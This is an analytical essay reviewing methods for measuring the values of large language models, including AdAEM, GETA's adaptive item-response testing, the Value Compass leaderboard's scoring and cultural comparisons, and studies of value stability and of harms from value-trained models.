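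By July 2025, the platform paper described an objective with two parts. One rewards differences between models, the other rewards questions that draw out the models' values, and a weight sets the balance. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *AdAEM*, spell out an objective of this kind. For each question, their program tries to maximise

Σᵢ { αᵢ KL[pᵢ ‖ p_M] + (β/2) Σᵥ |q(v) − pᵢ(v)| }

Here pᵢ is the distribution of values in model i's answers, p_M is the average of these distributions across all models, weighted by αᵢ, and q is the distribution of values in the question itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The left-hand term is therefore large when models depart from the average, and the right-hand term is large when the values in a model's answer differ from those in the question. The weight β was 1.

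The right-hand term discounts values that appear in an answer only because the question raised them. A question about army discipline, for example, will bring up conformity whatever the model's values are. But the term also favours questions whose values do not appear in the models' answers, so a good question may lose out merely because a direct answer to it stays on the same theme.

AdAEM began with 1,535 general topics and divided its search between promising topics and ones it had hardly tried. Four cheaper models helped refine the questions, and nine models, including those four, helped score them. This produced 12,310 questions on controversial issues, such as whether limits on campaign finance reduce the political influence of private wealth. The 2026 conference version by Yao, Duan and colleagues still covers only Schwartz's values and only English. The group has published the questions,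 so they too can end up in training data unless someone keeps renewing them.

### What selection does to the differences

Yao and colleagues compared static and evolving questions on four models, and the evolving questions separated the models more clearly. The AdAEM paper reports a similar comparison with a GPT-4 model, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4. These four had very similar profiles on all ten values in Schwartz's own questionnaire, but differed much more on the AdAEM questions.

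This is to be expected, because the questions were chosen because models disagree on them, and at least three of the four models had helped to choose them. Duan and colleagues treat similar profiles as a fault in the older tests. They find it counterintuitive, for example, that a Chinese and an American model should place equal importance on hedonism. But the two may do so, since models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. A method that searches for disagreement will usually find some, even between similar models.

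A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models answer 100 ordinary questions and both support benevolence on 90 of them. They disagree on the other ten, where model A supports it on eight and opposes it on two, and model B does the reverse. Their conformity scores on all 100 questions are 0.96 and 0.84, a gap of 0.12. On the ten disputed questions alone, the scores are 0.6 and −0.6, and the gap is ten times as large. Model A still scores higher, and the test needs far fewer questions to show it, but the size of the gap no longer indicates how often a user would notice a difference.

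Selecting questions with high entropy also favors those the recognizer scores inconsistently. If it scores one model's ambiguous answer +1 and another's −1, the entropy is high even when the answers mean much the same. CLAVE, the platform's recognizer, mislabels about a quarter of ordinary texts on Schwartz's values. Asking the chosen questions again and scoring only the new answers would remove some of the random error, but not the questions that regularly confuse the recognizer.

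AdAEM's scoring widens the gaps further. A model's score is its win rate against other models, so a small but consistent lead can produce a large difference in scores. On tradition, o3-mini scored 98.8 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.06.

There is reasonable evidence that the questions measure something real. When Duan and colleagues told o3-mini to favour a particular value, its score on that value rose by 31 per cent, scores on conflicting values fell by 58 per cent, and scores on related values rose by 17 per cent. Results were also fairly consistent across five random parts of the question set. The method can detect a large, deliberate change in what a model writes, but it would be a mistake to read its scores as the size of the natural differences between models.

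### GETA: estimating difficulty and conformity together

Makers of school and psychological tests have long had to compare people who answer different questions. Their solution is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person. Jiang and colleagues apply it to models in GETA, short for Generative Evolving Testing of Values. The probability that a model gives an acceptable answer is

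p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

where a is the model's value conformity, b is the difficulty of the item, and c is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty. If a equals b, the probability is one half.

In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo has to name the virtue or vice in a short description of someone's behaviour. After the first item, its estimated conformity is a = 1.5112. The second item has b = 1.2756 and c = 2.7717. Multiplying a − b (0.2356) by c gives 0.653, so p, the model's chance of doing well on the item, is about 0.66. The model does poorly, so its estimate drops to 1.4101 and GETA generates an easier item. After another poor result, the estimate falls to 0.8054, which would put the model's chance on the second item at about 0.21. Early in the test, a few answers can evidently move the estimate a long way.

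An item says most about a model when the model has an even chance of passing it, so GETA aims for items with b close to a and a high c. Ordinary adaptive tests pick such items from a fixed pool. GETA writes new ones in a loop:

1. It estimates each model's conformity from the answers so far.
2. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B generates 100 new items near the right difficulty for that model.
3. All the models answer them, and GETA estimates how difficult the items really are.
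4. The ten items closest to the target update the model's score. Items that miss by a wide margin go into a training set for the generator.

Jiang and colleagues ran ten rounds with eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They started with 15,000 items from existing datasets, 5,000 each on social bias, ethics and toxicity. GETA's scoring needs only about 150 adaptive items, as they emphasise, but the settings imply that the generator writes about 8,000 items per topic, all of which the eight models have to answer.

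On bias, the fixed test ranked Llama-2-7B last of the eight models, while the new method, GETA, ranked it first. A closer look supported GETA's surprising placement of Llama-2-7B above the much larger Llama-2-70B. About 40 per cent of the smaller model's responses were biased, compared with 81 per cent of the larger model's. Jiang and colleagues think the larger model may follow instructions too readily and choose between two options even when both are prejudiced.

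That explanation also shows that some of GETA's items are forced choices. GETA is called "generative" because of how it produces its questions. Items that ask a model to choose between two phrases, or to name a virtue, are still close to the discriminative tests that Value Compass is meant to replace.

Jiang and colleagues checked GETA's validity, the extent to which it measures what it should, by correlating its scores with scores on public safety leaderboards, on unseen items from the same sources, and on out-of-distribution items, which come from other datasets on the same topics. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The correlations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no correlation. The last column converts the overall figure back to the usual scale from −1 to 1.

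| Version | Leaderboards | Unseen items | Out-of-distribution items | Overall | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.793 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Generator not retrained | 0.866 | 0.949 | 0.790 | 0.868 | 0.74 |
| No item generator | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.859 | 0.72 |
| No variational estimation | 0.431 | 0.527 | 0.505 | 0.488 | −0.02 |
| Neither generator nor variational estimation | 0.643 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.759 | 0.52 |

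Most of the gain comes from variational estimation, which uses neural networks to estimate a range of plausible values for conformity and difficulty. The older method, maximum likelihood, finds the single best-fitting value for each. Jiang and colleagues chose variational estimation because it needs less data, and they had eight models to test rather than thousands of people. Without it, the full system's scores have almost no relation to the reference scores, and adding the generator makes the results worse.

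The item generator, which makes the test evolve, adds very little. It raises the overall figure from 0.859 to 0.875, a difference that could easily be chance with only eight models. On out-of-distribution items, validity was higher without the generator. Jiang and colleagues point out that the two sets of comparison items are dated, whereas leaderboards often add harder questions. This could explain why the generator helps little on the older items, but agreement with leaderboards whose questions are also chosen for difficulty isn't independent proof that difficult questions are the right ones to use.

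GETA's results also don't carry over directly to Value Compass's basic values, because Jiang and colleagues did not test any of Schwartz's ten. Questions about bias and toxicity have an acceptable answer, so an item can be called difficult when few models give it. That definition doesn't work for hedonism or tradition, because there is no right amount of either. One could instead define difficulty as how strongly a question discourages a model from supporting the value, but someone would first have to show that models can be ranked consistently on such a scale. The platform's conformity formula averages the labels without using a difficulty scale.

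## What the leaderboard computes and reports

The platform's main page ranks 33 models by a single total score within each of the four value systems. Each total has a page that shows the model's score on each dimension and sample answers that agree or conflict with each value. Most visitors will look first at the total, which depends on how much weight each value is given.

### From separate scores to one ranking

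In the January 2025 design, Yao and colleagues multiply each of a model's scores by a weight and add up the results:

Align(M, W) = Σᵢ wᵢ Sᵢ

Sᵢ is model M's value conformity score on value i, and wᵢ is that value's weight. Every weight is 1 by default, and excluding a value sets its weight to 0. In Value Compass's July paper, users can choose their own weights, and the default total is an average, which ranks models in the same order as an equally weighted sum.

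The method comes from welfare economics, where a social welfare function combines the well-being of many people into one measure of a society's welfare. The July paper names two alternatives to the weighted sum, "Rawlsian" and "Bernoulli-Nash", without defining them. A Rawlsian function measures a society's welfare by its worst-off member, so a model's overall score would be its lowest individual score. A Bernoulli-Nash function multiplies the scores.

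In an invented example, model A scores 80 on universalism and 20 on power, and model B scores 60 on both.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 50 | 60 | B |
| Power excluded | 80 | 60 | A |
| Rawlsian (minimum) | 20 | 60 | B |
| Bernoulli-Nash (product) | 1,600 | 3,600 | B |

With weights in between, A overtakes B once universalism counts more than twice as much as power.

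Taking the minimum or the product of scores makes sense when they measure different people's welfare, because a high total shouldn't excuse leaving someone in misery. It is hard to see why a low score on power should count as heavily, since a model that cares little about status wrongs nobody. The two rules fit the safety categories better, where a good average could hide one serious failing. The product also requires scores that are never negative, but conformity scores can be.

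The equal-weight average also handles conflicting values poorly. Power and universalism lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so psychologists would expect to find A's profile in people. B's profile is harder to interpret, because B may weigh the two values evenly or may express whichever value a question raises. Its average benefits either way.

Psychologists avoid this problem by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores, since some people rate everything as important. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the recommended practice in value research. After the subtraction, every profile adds up to zero. A has +30 and −30, and B has 0 and 0. The leaderboard's total for Schwartz's values is therefore the quantity psychologists remove before comparing people's priorities.

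Value Compass's results report describes o3-mini, Qwen-Max and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having more pronounced value profiles than other models, whose answers may contain fewer signs of any value and so get lower totals. The recognizer scores a neutral answer 0, so a model with a dry, factual style can rank low without ever opposing a value. The report's other explanation is that the three models are better aligned with human interests, and the totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

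### What the models scored in early 2025

On Schwartz's values, the models scored highest on universalism, benevolence, security and self-direction. Achievement, conformity and tradition came in the middle, and stimulation, hedonism and power at the bottom. Value Compass notes that this resembles the pan-cultural baseline, the order of importance that researchers typically find when they compare value surveys from many societies. In the data that Rozen and colleagues used, from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, benevolence ranked highest and power lowest. Individual models differed, with o3-mini, for example, scoring higher on self-direction and stimulation, and DeepSeek-V3 on conformity.

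A study by Han and colleagues gives some independent support for this order. It had 44 models rate answers instead of writing them, and they put benevolence, security and self-direction first. Power was again near the bottom, but so were achievement and tradition, which Value Compass places in the middle. The overlap is reassuring because the methods differ so much. But developers train chatbots to be considerate and careful, and a chatbot has few occasions to seek status or pleasure for itself, so a similar order could arise even if the models have nothing like human priorities.

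Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on moral foundations, at 68.36, and did well on all five. Models from OpenAI, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek tended to score poorly on fairness and sanctity, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on loyalty and authority. Proprietary models scored well above open ones on this test. Value Compass attributes the gap to safety training beyond instruction tuning. It treats models with "instruct" in their names as lacking that training, but a name doesn't reliably show how a developer trained a model, so the explanation needs better evidence.

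Most advanced models scored very high on the safety taxonomy, often above 90. They did best on human autonomy and information safety, and worst on toxicity and misinformation, where harm is harder to define. The safety test is static, although the platform is advertised as using evolving questions. It shows a clear ceiling effect, and Phi-3-Medium, a fairly small open model from Microsoft, even scored higher than o3-mini.

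The moral foundations scores are much lower, and Value Compass concludes from this that static tests overestimate safety. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the two tests cover different things and the moral foundations questions are designed to get harder.

In the value system built from models' own words, models scored higher on serving the user than on their own competence, and higher on friendliness than on ideals. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini were among the top performers.

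Models from the same family had similar profiles. This was true of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and of three 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Shared training data and methods are a plausible reason. Size still seems to matter, since Han and colleagues found that the larger models in a family differed more in how they rated different values.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, showed little gain in safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on both the safety and the moral foundations tests, but Anthropic's training differs from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's in many other ways. Comparisons between models from the same company are more useful. OpenAI's o3-mini was not clearly better than its GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 was not consistently better than DeepSeek-V3. These few comparisons from early 2025 aren't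 enough to tell whether reasoning makes models safer in general.

### Whose values do the models share?

The platform also compares models with countries, using data from the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey. In the January design, Yao and colleagues turned a country's value priorities into weights and calculated each model's weighted sum. This was flawed because, for any country, a model that scored 90 on all ten values would beat one that scored 80 on the country's top-priority values and 20 on the rest.

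By July, the platform instead calculated the correlation between a model's ten scores and a country's ten. A correlation depends on which values are relatively high or low, not on their overall level, so a model no longer gains by scoring high on everything. This improves the cultural comparison and brings it close to the psychologists' practice of subtracting the average. The Value Compass project page still describes the weighted sum.

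Most models matched the values of France, the United Kingdom and the United States best, followed by China. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, both from Chinese companies, did not match China markedly better than other models did. Value Compass calls this a clear Western bias and suggests that Western text dominates the training data, including non-English text, which is often translated from English.

That conclusion calls for caution. Each correlation rests on only ten pairs of numbers, and because most societies rank the values in roughly the same order, a model that fits one country will tend to fit the others too. Small errors could therefore change which country comes first. China's fourth place is also hard to interpret without knowing which countries came below it, and the Value Compass team acknowledges in its July paper that the comparison covers only a few cultures. The human scores also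 come from questionnaires, while the models' scores come from free text, and the team itself argues that these two methods give different results for models.

A model that matches France better than any other country may still have values quite different from those of the French. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from models to the countries in the World Values Survey and found that most models were far from even the nearest country. A correlation can miss such a gap because it ignores the overall level of the scores.

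The two projects also differ on which values models prioritise. Stimulation ranks near the bottom in Value Compass, but Zhang and colleagues list it as the most prominent value of GPT-4o and several other leading models. Most of these models were closest to a human type that combined high stimulation, power and self-direction and included only 10.5 per cent of respondents.

Part of this disagreement may come from the way Zhang and colleagues convert survey answers into Schwartz's values. In their results, power is the second most prominent value for people worldwide, but it ranks last in the human data used by Rozen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' labels for individual values therefore need checking. The measured distance between models and people is probably more reliable, provided the conversion treats both alike.

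### How stable are the profiles?

A model's place in a value ranking means little if its values change with the wording of the prompt. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten. Each model answered it 300 times with each of five prompts. Given only the basic instructions, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for people close to you 18th, while people rank these values 16th and first.

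In another prompt, the researchers told the models to answer as a person who holds one particular value, varying the value between runs. Averaged over these runs, the models' rankings correlated with the human ranking at roughly 0.75 to 0.85. The relations between values also became much more like those found in humans, with neighbouring values on the circle rising and falling together. One added sentence therefore determined whether GPT-4 appeared to share human priorities. These were older models answering a questionnaire, and free-text answers may be steadier, but Value Compass would need evidence that its rankings hold when users set up a conversation differently.

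Zhang and colleagues varied the situation in the prompt, for example by adding economic pressure or a strict social hierarchy. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. If this carries over to Value Compass, the values at the top of its order are fairly reliable, and differences between models on power or hedonism are less reliable. Reasoning before answering made models 10 to 14 per cent less sensitive to most of these pressures but 13 per cent more sensitive to descriptions of risk.

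Profiles also changed between releases within the same family, so a score applies to a particular version of a model. This is compatible with the similarity within families on the leaderboard, which is mostly between models of about the same age.

Context can also matter within a single value. Shen and colleagues compared people and models in education, healthcare, public services and collaborative writing, and found that values shifted between these settings. People prioritized national security, which models often rejected. Value Compass has a single security dimension covering both society and the individual, so a model could score high on it while disagreeing with people about national security.

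### Case studies and a user study

Value Compass's July paper presents two case studies to show that the platform's scores match behaviour. In one, models answer a question comparing learning through experience with traditional, structured teaching. o3-mini, which scores high on self-direction and stimulation, favours learning through experience, while DeepSeek-R1, which leans towards conformity, favours standardised lessons.

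The other question is whether Charlemagne's legal reforms helped to stabilise and unite society. o3-mini writes about empathy and shared responsibility, while Gemini 2.0 Pro writes about obedience and royal authority. The team links o3-mini's answer to universalism and benevolence, and Gemini's to power.

These examples illustrate what a score means, but they don't validate the accuracy of the results, although the paper says such "obvious value-behavior correlations" do. The platform calculates its scores from answers to questions of this kind, so the examples don't test the scores against separate behaviour. The team also selected the examples, and two that fit would be easy to find even if the scores predicted little. The Charlemagne example is especially weak because explaining how an emperor kept control is not the same as approving of it. The project's own results report repeats the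 school example but calls such correlations weak.

A proper test would check whether the scores predict what models do in new situations. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) studies the gap between the values models state and the advice they give. It warns that automated value audits could create a false sense of safety if they replace human oversight.

The team also asked 20 people to try the platform, according to the July paper, although its appendix still gives the number as 15. Of the 20, seven worked on AI safety and alignment, five in other areas of AI and eight outside AI. Participants looked at several existing safety platforms and at Value Compass, then answered nine questions on a seven-point scale. They generally found Value Compass useful and more informative than the others. Its score on a standard usability questionnaire was 81.5 out of 100, which the paper describes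 as better than 90 per cent of applications.

All the participants were colleagues, interns or students from nearby universities, and each session took less than 20 minutes. The study is reasonable evidence that people like them can navigate the site, but it can't show that the scores are right, since a site with wrong scores could be just as easy to use.

### Training models towards a value

An experiment by some of the same researchers gives better evidence for a link between values and behaviour. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 versions of Llama-2-7B, each towards a different set of Schwartz priorities. Fourteen of these sets were extreme, with one value or group of related values rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from the European Social Survey respondents whose priorities were closest to the extreme ones.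 Each model learned to write arguments that fitted its assigned values and then to predict how far it should agree with statements about them.

On prompts chosen for their toxicity, the value-trained models had a 31 per cent chance of producing toxic text, compared with 17 per cent for the original model. Only five of the more than 8,000 training texts were potentially toxic, so toxic training data doesn't explain the increase. Further training alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because the chance was only about 5 or 6 per cent for versions trained on general instructions and about 18 per cent for one trained to summarise conversations.

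Choi and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests and measured which values were associated with which kinds of harm. As common sense would suggest, hedonism was associated with more harmful answers about sex and physical harm, and achievement with less hate speech. Power was associated with more hate speech but less deception, violence and invasion of privacy. The researchers suggest that the arguments for power in the training data often call for preventing violence, which would make this result partly a product of the dataset.

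Universalism, one of the values on which leaderboard models score highest, was associated with more harmful answers to requests for deception and political campaigning. A high score on an admirable value therefore does not guarantee safety. But the study compared ten values with 25 categories of harm, so some of the 250 associations would look strong by chance. It is also easy to find a psychological explanation for an association after seeing it.

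The researchers also told models to disregard the value linked to a risk. For deception, which was linked to universalism, this lowered the average harm score of value-trained models from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, while a direct instruction to be safe lowered it to 2.91. In three newer models without value training, the score fell by only 0.27 to 0.45 points, and the safety instruction worked better in two of them. The experiment didn't include an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from suppressing universalism and how much would have come from any added instruction that made the model more cautious.
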